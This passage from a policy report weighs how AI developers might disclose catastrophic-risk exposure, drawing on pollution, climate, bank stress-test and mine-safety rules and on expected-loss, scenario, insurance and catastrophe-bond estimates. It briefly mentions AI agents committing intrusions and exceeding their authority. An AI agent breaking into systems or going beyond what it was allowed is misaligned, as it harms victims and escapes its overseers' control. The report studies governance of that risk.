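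### Which AI harms resemble a polluted site

The table compares these precedents and three kinds of AI harm on the five conditions for a precedent to carry over.

| | Existing obligation | Past losses | Facts an outsider can check | Reader who can act | Payer who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund clean-up | Yes | Many sites | Contamination, yes; the company's share, less easily | EPA | Often; other polluters may owe the shortfall |
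| Closure cost in the accounts | Yes | Many closures | Mostly | Investors and licensing agencies | Not guaranteed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | To report, not to pay | Not needed | Partly, since factories estimate | Residents, journalists, investors | Not needed |
| Mine bond | Yes | Many mines | Yes | State, which can refuse a permit | Yes with a surety; doubtful with a self-bond |
| Reactor fund | Yes | Some reactors | Yes | NRC | Usually, if investments hold up |
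| Intrusion by an AI agent | Unsettled | Few | Yes, if the developer kept logs | Victim and authorities | Usually |
| Model released for download | Unsettled | Few | The release, yes; later uses, rarely | Authorities, but nobody can recall the copies | Depends on the harm |
| Future AI catastrophe | No | None on this scale | Safeguards, but not the probability | Authorities, before it happens | No |

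An intrusion that an AI agent has already committed is the closest match to a polluted site. The victim is identifiable, and investigators can estimate the cost of tracing what the agent did, changing passwords and restoring systems. A developer could follow ASC 410-30 and estimate the cost of the investigation separately, before anybody knew the total damage. But there is no law like Superfund to determine who must pay. If a statute required developers to investigate break-ins by their agents and inform the victims, the cost of that work would become a liability when the break-in happened, whether or not anyone sued. A victim such as Hugging Face would also not have to identify the attacker alone.

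A model that anyone can download resembles buried waste in some ways. It already exists, outsiders can test it for dangerous abilities, and it may cause harm years after the company has moved on. But the developer cannot estimate a clean-up cost, because it has no way to find and delete every copy. The eventual loss also depends on what strangers do with the model, whereas engineers can study how chemicals spread through the ground. A developer could still report which versions it has released, how often people have downloaded them, and what dangerous flaws it has found since. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it after finding a flaw, unless someone has already stolen the weights.

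The accounting rules for pollution would not bring a future pandemic or attack on infrastructure into a company's accounts, because neither has a site or a known clean-up cost. Most developers could not afford a bond large enough to cover such an event. The Toxics Release Inventory is a more useful model because it never depended on an obligation to pay. Developers could publish comparable figures on break-ins by their agents, failed safety tests and the number of people with access to model weights. But a company that monitored all of its agents would report more break-ins than one that monitored a tenth of them, so developers would have an incentive to monitor less. They would therefore need to publish, with each count, the share of their agents' activity that they had checked.

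## What disclosure rules for climate, bank failure and mine safety achieved

Lawmakers have also used disclosure rules to address dangers that do not appear among a company's debts, including climate change, the collapse of large banks and deaths in mines. Companies that report on climate usually choose which scenarios to describe, whereas bank supervisors set the scenarios themselves and make banks show whether they would survive. Mine owners have the simplest task because they only repeat government inspectors' findings in their financial reports.

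### Climate scenarios

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its 2017 recommendations list 11 disclosures about how a company governs, plans for, manages and measures climate risk. One is a description of how the company's strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one in which governments limit warming to 2°C or less.

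A company that discloses a scenario does not have to say how likely it is. A cement maker that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would pay $500 million a year if governments charged $100 a tonne, and $100 million if they charged $20. Investors can use both figures without agreeing on which charge is more likely. An AI developer could likewise describe what an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost without saying how likely the attack is.

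IFRS S2, which the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023, builds on the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures. It binds companies only where a country adopts it. A company must analyze climate scenarios and explain why it chose them, along with its assumptions and time horizon. It must also estimate the financial effects it expects, as a single amount or a range. But it may leave out the numbers if they would be too uncertain to be useful, as long as it explains why and describes the effects in words. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would almost certainly claim this exemption for a pandemic. Two developers could also choose such different scenarios that nobody could compare their reports.

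Even companies that supported the recommendations struggled to follow them in full. In its last progress report, in 2023, the task force found that only 4% of the companies it reviewed made all 11 disclosures.

### Risk to the company and harm by the company

The cement maker's $500 million is the company's own carbon cost. It excludes the damage that the emissions do to farmers or coastal towns, and neither the TCFD nor IFRS S2 calls for that figure. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report both how sustainability matters affect the business and how the business affects people and the environment, which Mondaq's *Simplification In Action* calls the "double materiality principle".

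Under the European standards that came with the directive, companies assess a possible harm by its severity and likelihood, and severity includes how hard the harm would be to repair. A developer applying that test could not ignore the $4.6 trillion of damage that Baker's hypothetical shareholders would not bear. Double materiality is therefore the closest thing in existing law to a duty to disclose catastrophic-risk exposure. It still falls short because the standards have no topic for AI catastrophes, so a developer would have to decide for itself whether such a catastrophe was likely and severe enough to report.

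### Where the climate rules stand

| Rule | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule (2024) | Material climate risks, some emissions, scenario analysis | Never took effect; SEC has proposed to rescind it |
| California SB 253 | Annual emissions, for companies with revenue above $1 billion | Partly in force; a court has blocked reporting on suppliers and customers |
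| California SB 261 | Report on climate-related financial risk every two years, for companies with revenue above $500 million | Blocked |
| EU CSRD | Impacts and risks, for companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | In force with a much smaller scope |

The SEC approved its climate disclosure rule in March 2024 by three votes to two, put it on hold a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in 2025. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the agency now thinks it never had the authority to adopt the rule. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said repeal would "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", according to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026). At the end of August, the agency told the court it was still reviewing the more than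 19,000 comments it had received (Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026)). It does not appear to have held a final vote since.

Atkins's objection would apply even more strongly to a rule on AI catastrophes, because the rule's main purpose would be to change what developers do. The SEC is therefore unlikely to write such a rule under its general powers while he leads the agency, but Congress could pass a law requiring one.

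In California, a federal appeals court blocked all of SB 261 and part of SB 253 on 9 November 2026, on free-speech grounds. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the ruling a partial victory for the business groups that sued. Under SB 253, companies must still report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2), but not emissions by their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). An estimate cited in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* puts Scope 3 at 11.4 times the other two combined, on average, so the remaining requirement may cover only about 8% of a typical company's emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) warns that a lower court will probably block all of SB 253 if it finds that Scope 3 cannot be separated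 from the rest.

The EU has scaled back its reporting rules. The directive originally came with well over 1,000 data points. In February 2026 the EU published amendments that raised the size thresholds and dropped a planned move to stricter audits, but kept the principle of double materiality (Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026)). The European Commission adopted shorter reporting standards in July, according to EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026). Companies that are still covered but had not yet started reporting will publish their first reports in 2028. The largest companies already report, but they do not have to include the financial effects they anticipate from certain sustainability risks until the 2027 financial year.

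The directive may also cover American developers. It applies to a non-EU parent company with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU if one of its EU subsidiaries or branches has turnover above €200 million. In its *Omnibus I Update* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the first reports from such companies in 2029, under separate standards that the EU has yet to draft. Those standards would be an obvious place to add a question about catastrophic harm from AI.

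In both California and Europe, requirements for forward-looking climate disclosures have fared worse than the requirement to report past emissions. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so a report on the risk of one would be almost entirely forward-looking.

### What companies did after reporting their emissions

Since 2013, Britain has required its listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, but not to emit less. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether emissions fell anyway. They took the verified emissions of individual plants from the register of the EU's carbon market, matched each plant to the company that owned it, and followed both over about ten years. They compared plants owned by British listed companies with plants owned by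 listed companies in other European countries.

British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the comparison group, and emitted about 10% less per pound of sales. Their gross margins did not change significantly, which suggests that the cuts cost them little, though they may not have been free.

The plant-level figures were already public before 2013, and more than two-thirds of the British companies had volunteered information to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a reporting forum. The new law mainly added one total per company to a document that shareholders receive. Downar and colleagues think this worked as a "pillory", because outsiders no longer had to trace each power station or steel mill to its parent company.

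The result has some weaknesses. Companies may have outsourced polluting work or shifted it to plants outside Europe, which the register does not cover, although Downar and colleagues cite research that found no sign of such shifting. The same British law also introduced other environmental reporting. Britain's minimum carbon price for power stations, set in 2013, is an obvious rival explanation, though some of the British-owned plants were elsewhere in Europe, where it did not apply.

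Three other studies that the paper summarizes also found emissions cuts after reporting became mandatory, including one by Tomar on large American facilities that report to the EPA. Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that the EPA has nevertheless proposed ending most of this reporting and has moved the deadline for the 2025 figures to March 2027.

All of these studies concern gas that companies had already emitted. They suggest that an AI developer might respond to a published count of its own failures, but they give no reason to think that writing about scenarios would make it safer. Companies with more plants, more foreign emissions and more lines of business cut their emissions less, so a count might affect Anthropic more than Alphabet, which has more lines of business.

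### How supervisors test banks

Bank stress tests also use scenarios, but the banks do not choose them. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical recession, with quarterly figures for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Large banks give the Fed detailed data on their loans and securities, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses. The biggest banks also run the scenario through their own models.

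Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its risk-adjusted assets, and the scenario would reduce this to 8%. The Fed adds the fall of four percentage points to a legal minimum of 4.5%, so the bank normally has to hold at least 8.5%. (The real calculation also adds planned dividends and, for the largest banks, further charges.) A bank that would lose more in the scenario has to hold more capital today. None of the climate rules ties a requirement like this to a company's answer.

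The Fed publishes each bank's projected losses and capital but keeps the data on individual loans confidential. For years it also withheld the details of its models, because a bank that knew them could buy more of the assets whose risk the models understated. Banks complained that they could not plan around secret models, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them. An AI regulator that scored developers on safety tests would also have to choose between publishing the tests and keeping them secret.

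The best evidence on publishing results comes from the first American bank stress test, in 2009, when the Fed examined 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied share prices and found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found unusually large price movements and heavy trading around the results of later tests, especially for riskier banks.

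These studies show that investors can learn something new from a supervisor's figures, but not that publication by itself made banks safer, because the Fed could also order banks to raise capital. In 2009 the government also stood ready to supply the money if private investors would not. A report that an AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe might have a very different effect if nobody could make the developer raise more money or take less risk.

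### Planning for a bank's failure

Large American banks also have to write resolution plans, or "living wills", that describe how the authorities could wind up the bank without a panic or bailout. Each bank publishes a short version and gives a separate, confidential version to the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies can reject a plan, restrict the bank's growth if it does not fix the problems and, after two years, make it sell parts of its business. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo's second attempt also fell short, and the agencies barred it from setting up new foreign units until it had corrected the plan.

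A frontier developer could write a similar plan without estimating the cost of any catastrophe. The plan would have to explain how the developer could withdraw a dangerous model that hospitals or power companies relied on, and who would guard the model weights if the developer went bankrupt. Officials could rehearse parts of it, such as moving a hospital to another system.

Rehearsing a plan does not guarantee that anyone will use it. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged an emergency takeover by UBS, partly because they feared that carrying out the plan would spread the panic.

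### What the stress tests missed in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds lost value, because investors could buy new ones that paid more. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

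Silicon Valley Bank had not yet taken one of the Fed's stress tests, because rules from 2019 had delayed its first until 2024. But the test would probably have missed the problem. In the Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, a severe recession pushed short-term interest rates close to zero. Falling rates increase the value of existing bonds, so the bank's greatest weakness would have looked like a strength. The test also measures whether a bank has enough capital to absorb losses, not whether it has enough cash to survive a run. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, also after a run.

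Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the notes to its 2022 accounts showed investors about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its profit and its capital. A few analysts and journalists had pointed them out, but most depositors did not react until the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss.

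The bank's own calculations did not protect it either. According to the Fed's April 2023 review of the failure, the bank's internal model had shown a risk from rising rates. In 2022 the bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. Supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank when it failed, but the review found they had been too slow to force changes.

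AI regulators would be at least as likely to choose the wrong scenario. If they asked every developer about a biological attack, the companies would prepare for one, and a developer whose agents were more likely to disable a payments network could pass easily. In 2024 the Fed tried to correct this problem in its own tests by adding exploratory scenarios, including one with higher interest rates. It published only the combined results and did not use them to set capital requirements. British supervisors use a different remedy, the "reverse" stress test, in which a firm starts from its own failure and works backward to the events that could cause it.

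### Repeating mine inspections in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Three months later Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly about banks but included a mine safety provision that Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia had proposed. Section 1503 requires mine owners that file with the SEC to list serious safety citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a separate notice within four business days of an inspector's order about an imminent danger.

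In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) point out that the duty to report mine-safety citations has no materiality threshold. Berkshire Hathaway must report citations at mines owned by one of its energy companies, even though they are financially insignificant for a group of its size. A company's silence about citations is therefore easier to interpret than silence about environmental liabilities was.

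Section 1503 gave the public almost no new facts. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, had posted its findings online since 2000, usually within a day. But few people visited the site. It often recorded a mine under a subsidiary's name, so anyone who wanted a publicly traded company's safety record had to find out which mines the company owned and add up the results.

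Because only some mine owners file with the SEC, Christensen and colleagues could compare 2,726 mines covered by the rule with 23,533 that were not. They used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare how citations and injuries changed in each group after the law took effect. Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% at the covered mines relative to the others, or roughly one citation per 100 hours. Injuries fell by 13%.

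Christensen and colleagues checked whether public anger after the explosion could have produced the same pattern by hitting listed companies harder. They looked at a 2006 mine-safety law that had also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine, and found that listed companies' mines and other mines responded to it alike. Citations and injuries in the two groups had also moved in parallel before 2010. Minor citations did not rise, as would be expected if inspectors had started recording listed companies' serious violations as minor ones. The fall in injuries makes lenient inspection an even less likely explanation, although mines report their own injuries and could have become more reluctant to do so.

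But output per hour of work fell at the coal mines under the rule, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

Share prices may explain part of the effect. A notice of imminent danger came with an average fall of 0.41% in the company's share price. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, and funds that promised socially responsible investment reduced theirs the most. Executives also have to certify the reports, which makes it harder for them to claim that they did not know about conditions in their mines.

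It is harder to say whether section 1503 made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely. Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, far too few to detect a change. Injuries may fall because a mine has become safer in every way, or only because managers have fixed the hazards that inspectors cite most often. An AI developer could likewise reduce minor break-ins by its agents without making a catastrophe less likely.

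### What each precedent would need in AI

These rules depend mainly on what the company has to report and who receives it, and, like the Toxics Release Inventory, none of them depends on an existing debt.

Section 1503 requires companies to report countable facts that a government inspector has already recorded. AI has no such inspectors, and California, New York and Illinois keep incident reports secret, so a developer would have no official record to repeat in its annual report. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a short public entry for each incident that names the parent company and omits details that would help an attacker. The disclosure would not depend on past losses or the developer's ability to pay. But the rule would not cover OpenAI, which does not file with the SEC. Section 1503 likewise did not cover mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, and those mines improved less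 than the ones it covered.

Bank stress tests rely on decades of data about how borrowers behave in recessions, examiners who can inspect the loans, and the Fed's power to demand more capital. AI regulators have little data on even moderate disasters. A developer could still calculate losses for an official scenario, such as a week-long failure of hospital computer systems across one state, and an auditor could check the arithmetic and the number of hospitals that use the developer's models. But experts would still have to judge whether the model could cause such a failure at all.

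The bank rules are the only ones of the three that directly improve a company's ability to pay. A capital buffer of a few percent can absorb many of the losses in a recession, because most borrowers repay even then. It would cover little of the cost of a catastrophe that ran to several times what an AI developer was worth. An AI regulator would therefore need powers over the model as well as the company's money, such as the power to delay a release until the developer had fixed a weakness that the scenario exposed.

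Climate reporting is the weakest match of the three, both in how far outsiders can check the facts and in whether readers must act on them. Outsiders can check a company's emissions but can only dispute its assumptions about the distant future, and no supervisor has to respond to what the company reports. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that standardized AI disclosures could create strong incentives for safety through insurers, customers and investors, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. The European idea of reporting harm to others would be worth borrowing for catastrophic risk, with every developer required to use scenarios set by a regulator.

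## Estimating the size of the exposure

There are five main ways to estimate a developer's catastrophic-risk exposure. The developer can calculate an expected loss, estimate the losses in a set of scenarios, work out what loss would bankrupt it, ask forecasters, or find out what insurers and bond investors would charge to take the risk. These methods can give estimates for the same company that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

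### Expected loss

When several disasters are possible, the expected annual loss is the sum of each one's damage multiplied by its chance of happening that year. Suppose a developer has $900 billion in equity and no insurance, and faces three possible disasters (all figures are invented).

| Damage | Chance per year | Expected loss to society | Falls on the company | Falls on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
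| $50 billion | 1% | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | $2 billion | $180 million | $1.82 billion |
| Total | | $3.5 billion | $1.68 billion | $1.82 billion |

The company can lose no more than its equity, so the largest disaster would cost it $900 billion and everyone else $9.1 trillion. The table overstates what the company would likely pay, because it assumes that courts would make the company pay in full and that it could turn all its equity into cash.

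If the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 0.2% rather than 0.02%, society's expected loss rises about sixfold, to $21.5 billion a year, while the company's own expected loss rises only to $3.3 billion. The estimate therefore depends heavily on its least certain input, and managers who consider only their shareholders would give little weight to most of the increase.

Ten years without the disaster would be almost no evidence that its annual probability is 0.02% rather than 0.2%. The developer has a 99.8% chance of avoiding the disaster for a decade at the lower figure and a 98% chance at the higher one.

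Without past disasters to count, analysts can break the probability of a catastrophe into steps, such as the chance that someone attempts an attack, that the model gives decisive help, and that other defences fail. They can test some of these steps, for example by measuring how often testers get past a model's safeguards. But the errors multiply, so if each of three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

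Nuclear insurance offers a more hopeful precedent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that by the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite having very little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. (Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business.) But a reactor changes little from year to year. According to the same report, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so an estimate could be out of date before the developer published it.

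### Heavy tails

In the invented example, the $10 trillion disaster makes up less than 2% of the total chance of a disaster but 57% of the expected loss. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when a few extreme events account for much of the total. The average of past losses is then a poor estimate of the expected loss, because it is usually too low until an extreme event happens, and then it jumps.

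AI losses already vary enormously. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes them all to AI systems producing false content, but the settlement concerned copied books. An insurer covering AI risks in general would still struggle to say what an average claim costs.

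Even an accurate record of small incidents can mislead, because a developer's incident rate could fall while its exposure to a catastrophe grew. Trout and colleagues built rough indexes of incidents and usage from lawsuits, media reports, banned accounts, user numbers and similar data. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled, but usage grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths.

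### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If every business uses the same AI model and a flaw in that model causes the losses, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

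Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that this concentration is the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. The paper relies mostly on insurers' public descriptions, so its results show what insurers claim to cover rather than what they would pay.

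A regulator could sum developers' expected losses to get the industry's expected loss, even if the harms are correlated, but the total would not show how bad a single year could be. If someone found a way to bypass the safeguards on every company's models, all the developers could face claims at once, just as their share prices fell. Two developers might also report the same loss if an attacker could use both companies' models, and the regulator would count it twice.

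Better data on shared dependencies would help in estimating the exposure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to know what share of AI agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies and data sources, and say nobody tracks this systematically. Developers have some of the relevant data, such as how many hospitals or banks use each of their models.

### Scenarios

Insurers usually want a scenario to include more than an event and its cost. For an AI scenario, Trout and colleagues would include, among other things, how losses would spread, the "probable maximum loss", and the loss in a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year event. The last of these again requires an estimate of probability.

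A standard insurance measure can also leave out the worst outcomes. Insurance regulators typically base capital requirements on a 1-in-200-year loss, meaning a loss that a company has a 0.5% chance of reaching or exceeding in any year. For the invented developer, that loss is $50 billion, because the two larger disasters have a combined chance of only 0.22%. If the chance of the $10 trillion disaster rises tenfold, the expected loss is six times as large, but the 1-in-200-year loss is still $50 billion because the combined chance is still only 0.4%.

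A scenario without a probability avoids this problem, but its cost depends on what counts as damage. Trout and colleagues put the loss of life in the September 11 attacks at $14 billion and the loss of property at $42 billion, in 2026 dollars. With lost economic output, the total is about $150 billion. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Two developers could therefore give estimates for the same scenario that differed by a factor of 20 or more, without either making an arithmetic error.

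The estimate depends just as much on the value assigned to a life. Nearly 3,000 people died on September 11, so $14 billion is slightly less than $5 million each. At that rate, an accident that killed a million people would cost almost $5 trillion, before counting property damage. A regulator would have to set this value as well as the scenario. It could still pick the wrong events, as the Federal Reserve did before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

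### Working backward from insolvency

The first half of a reverse stress test is finding the loss that would leave the company unable to pay. The company can calculate this from its accounts and insurance policies, which an auditor can check, and doesn't need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much damage it would cause.

How much Anthropic could pay depends on which assets count. It could pay $131.7 billion from the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026, or $750 billion by Baker's rule of thumb, which counts half of its $1.5 trillion market value. A $500 billion judgment would bankrupt Anthropic if it could pay only from cash and short-term investments, but not if it could raise half its market value. The lower figure is safer because the disaster that led to the judgment would also reduce Anthropic's share price.

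The result also shows how large a loss must be before other people start to pay, but not how much they would pay. The hypothetical developer would report $900 billion whether its worst disaster cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. In the second half of the test, the managers have to imagine what could cause a loss that large, and they could easily miss an event that has never happened.

### How far forecasters disagree

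Published estimates of the most extreme outcome vary widely. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade equals about 1% a year or more. A reader of Soares's post suggested a $100 billion charge based on a forecast of 0.38% before 2100, or about 0.005% a year if spread evenly over 77 years. These annual rates differ by a factor of about 200, and a factor of ten was enough to transform the invented example. The two estimates may also define the disaster slightly differently. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% is harder to compare because it has no deadline.

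*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little consensus among experts about smaller catastrophes either, though many believe that frontier systems could soon cause major catastrophes and that developers would plausibly be liable for a large part of the damage.

A regulator could pay people to forecast honestly. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes regular surveys of experts, including the developers' own, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if they predict that 10% of the group will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, and 30% do, the people who gave that answer score well. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most of the others to be honest.

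Developers would have a reason to lie, because under the proposal their answers help set the fees they pay. The paper suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee, recruiting mostly independent experts and imposing heavy fines for collusion. These measures could reveal what experts really believe, but if the experts share a mistaken assumption, the survey will reward them for it. Nobody can correct the mistake by checking old forecasts against past catastrophes, because there is no record of any.

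A betting market would at least make forecasters risk money on their estimates. But nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out, so the price of such a bet is weak evidence about the probability of extinction.

### Why extinction has no price

The same reader values the world at twenty years of economic output, or about $2 quadrillion. Applying the September 11 value per life to eight billion people gives about $38 quadrillion. Neither figure includes people who would otherwise have been born later.

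Multiplying these values by the two yearly probabilities gives an expected loss of between $100 billion and about $380 trillion a year. On the reader's assumptions, the higher figure is almost four times the world's annual output. If a developer added either number to its other expected losses, the total would be so large that any differences between companies in their expected losses from smaller disasters would be negligible.

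A dollar figure for a loss is supposed to represent what could make up for it, or at least what people would pay to avoid it. Economists usually value lives from lost earnings or from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Neither method has a clear meaning for extinction, because nobody would be left to earn or be paid. Governments cannot cover the loss, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* calls them judgment-proof for existential risks. A developer can still describe how its systems might contribute to extinction, and give a probability if it has one, but it should leave extinction out of any dollar total.

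### What insurers sell and what they exclude

An insurer's price would be valuable because it comes from an outsider with money at stake. But insurers offer hardly any cover for catastrophes, and Anthropic itself warns that the whole industry may lack the capacity to provide it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The smallest disaster in the invented example is a thousand times larger than that limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

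CSIS describes a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Two of the three failures concern the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI. Smaller losses are easier to cover. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized businesses a policy that covers agents exceeding their authority, among other failures (National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*). Claims on that policy may eventually help insurers price ordinary accidents.

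Most insured AI risk falls under older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times, so insurers have promised to cover many losses they never priced. They are now trying to limit that exposure. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions for general liability policies, but Rosanes's account suggests that the records cover several types of business insurance.

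Many of the filings use the industry's standard template, published by the Insurance Services Office. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The narrower versions remove cover only for advertising injury, or only for harm from products and finished work. A builder who used AI for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim connected to that estimate.

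The 2,369 figure is a count of state-level records, not of insurers or policies, so one insurer that files the same form in many states can add many records. An insurer may also file a form and never use it. AIG told reporters that it adopts the standard forms automatically, and CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

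An exclusion also doesn't show how large an insurer thinks the risk is, because an insurer that expects large losses and one that cannot calculate them could file the same form. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they matter for a developer's exposure because they reduce the insurance available to pay victims when those businesses are liable.

### Reading a bond price

Catastrophe bonds might provide a price for the risk as well as money for disasters. Investors put money into a trust, receive yearly payments, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) calculates the yearly payment as the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss, which compensates investors for uncertainty. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the money in the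 trust each year. Both inputs are assumptions, because no market has priced such a bond.

Even a real price would be ambiguous. A payment of 12% could consist of an expected loss of 2% plus a risk premium of five times that loss, or an expected loss of 4% plus a premium of twice that loss. Investors could accept the same price even if their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of two.

The bonds would also be small, totaling $350 million to $500 million for five developers under the proposal. Investors cannot lose more than they put in, so once a disaster is large enough to use up their money, they lose the same amount whether it costs $50 billion or $10 trillion. The bonds' price would therefore indicate roughly how likely investors thought a payout was, but almost nothing about the size of the worst disasters.

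The definition of the payout event can distort the price further. For example, a bond might pay when an AI system gains unauthorized access to a set amount of resources, but that could happen without much harm, or not happen in a different kind of disaster. Tomei and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage as a case where such triggers did not match actual losses.

AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it also concedes that an AI disaster would probably push down technology shares just as bondholders lost their money. That alone could deter investors who thought a disaster very unlikely. Trout and colleagues add that outsiders know much less than developers about the risk, so somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it before investors could set a sensible price.

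### Whether such figures are false precision

| Method | Result for the invented developer | What it needs | Main weakness without past losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $3.5 billion a year | Probability and damage for each disaster | The rarest disaster decides the total |
| Fixed scenario | $10 trillion in the worst case | An event and rules for counting damage | The regulator may choose the wrong event |
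| Reverse stress test | $900 billion | Accounts and insurance policies | Ignores losses beyond the company's limit |
| Expert forecasts | $1.5 billion to $21.5 billion a year, if forecasts for the worst disaster run from zero to 0.2% | Honest, informed forecasters | No outcomes to show who is right |
| Insurance or bond price | None at this scale | Willing buyers and sellers | Covers only small losses, if any |

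Critics can reasonably object that a figure such as $3.5 billion looks more exact than it is. Publishing the range is more honest but may not help readers compare companies. If one developer reports $1.5 billion to $21.5 billion a year and another reports $2 billion to $30 billion, readers cannot tell which is more dangerous. The second might simply have searched harder for ways its models could cause harm.

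The objection is much weaker for figures that do not depend on a probability. Suppose a regulator gives two developers the same scenario, a disaster that causes $500 billion in losses. If one could pay $400 billion and the other $100 billion, the first would leave $100 billion unpaid and the second $400 billion, however likely the disaster is. An auditor could check most of the assets and insurance behind those figures.

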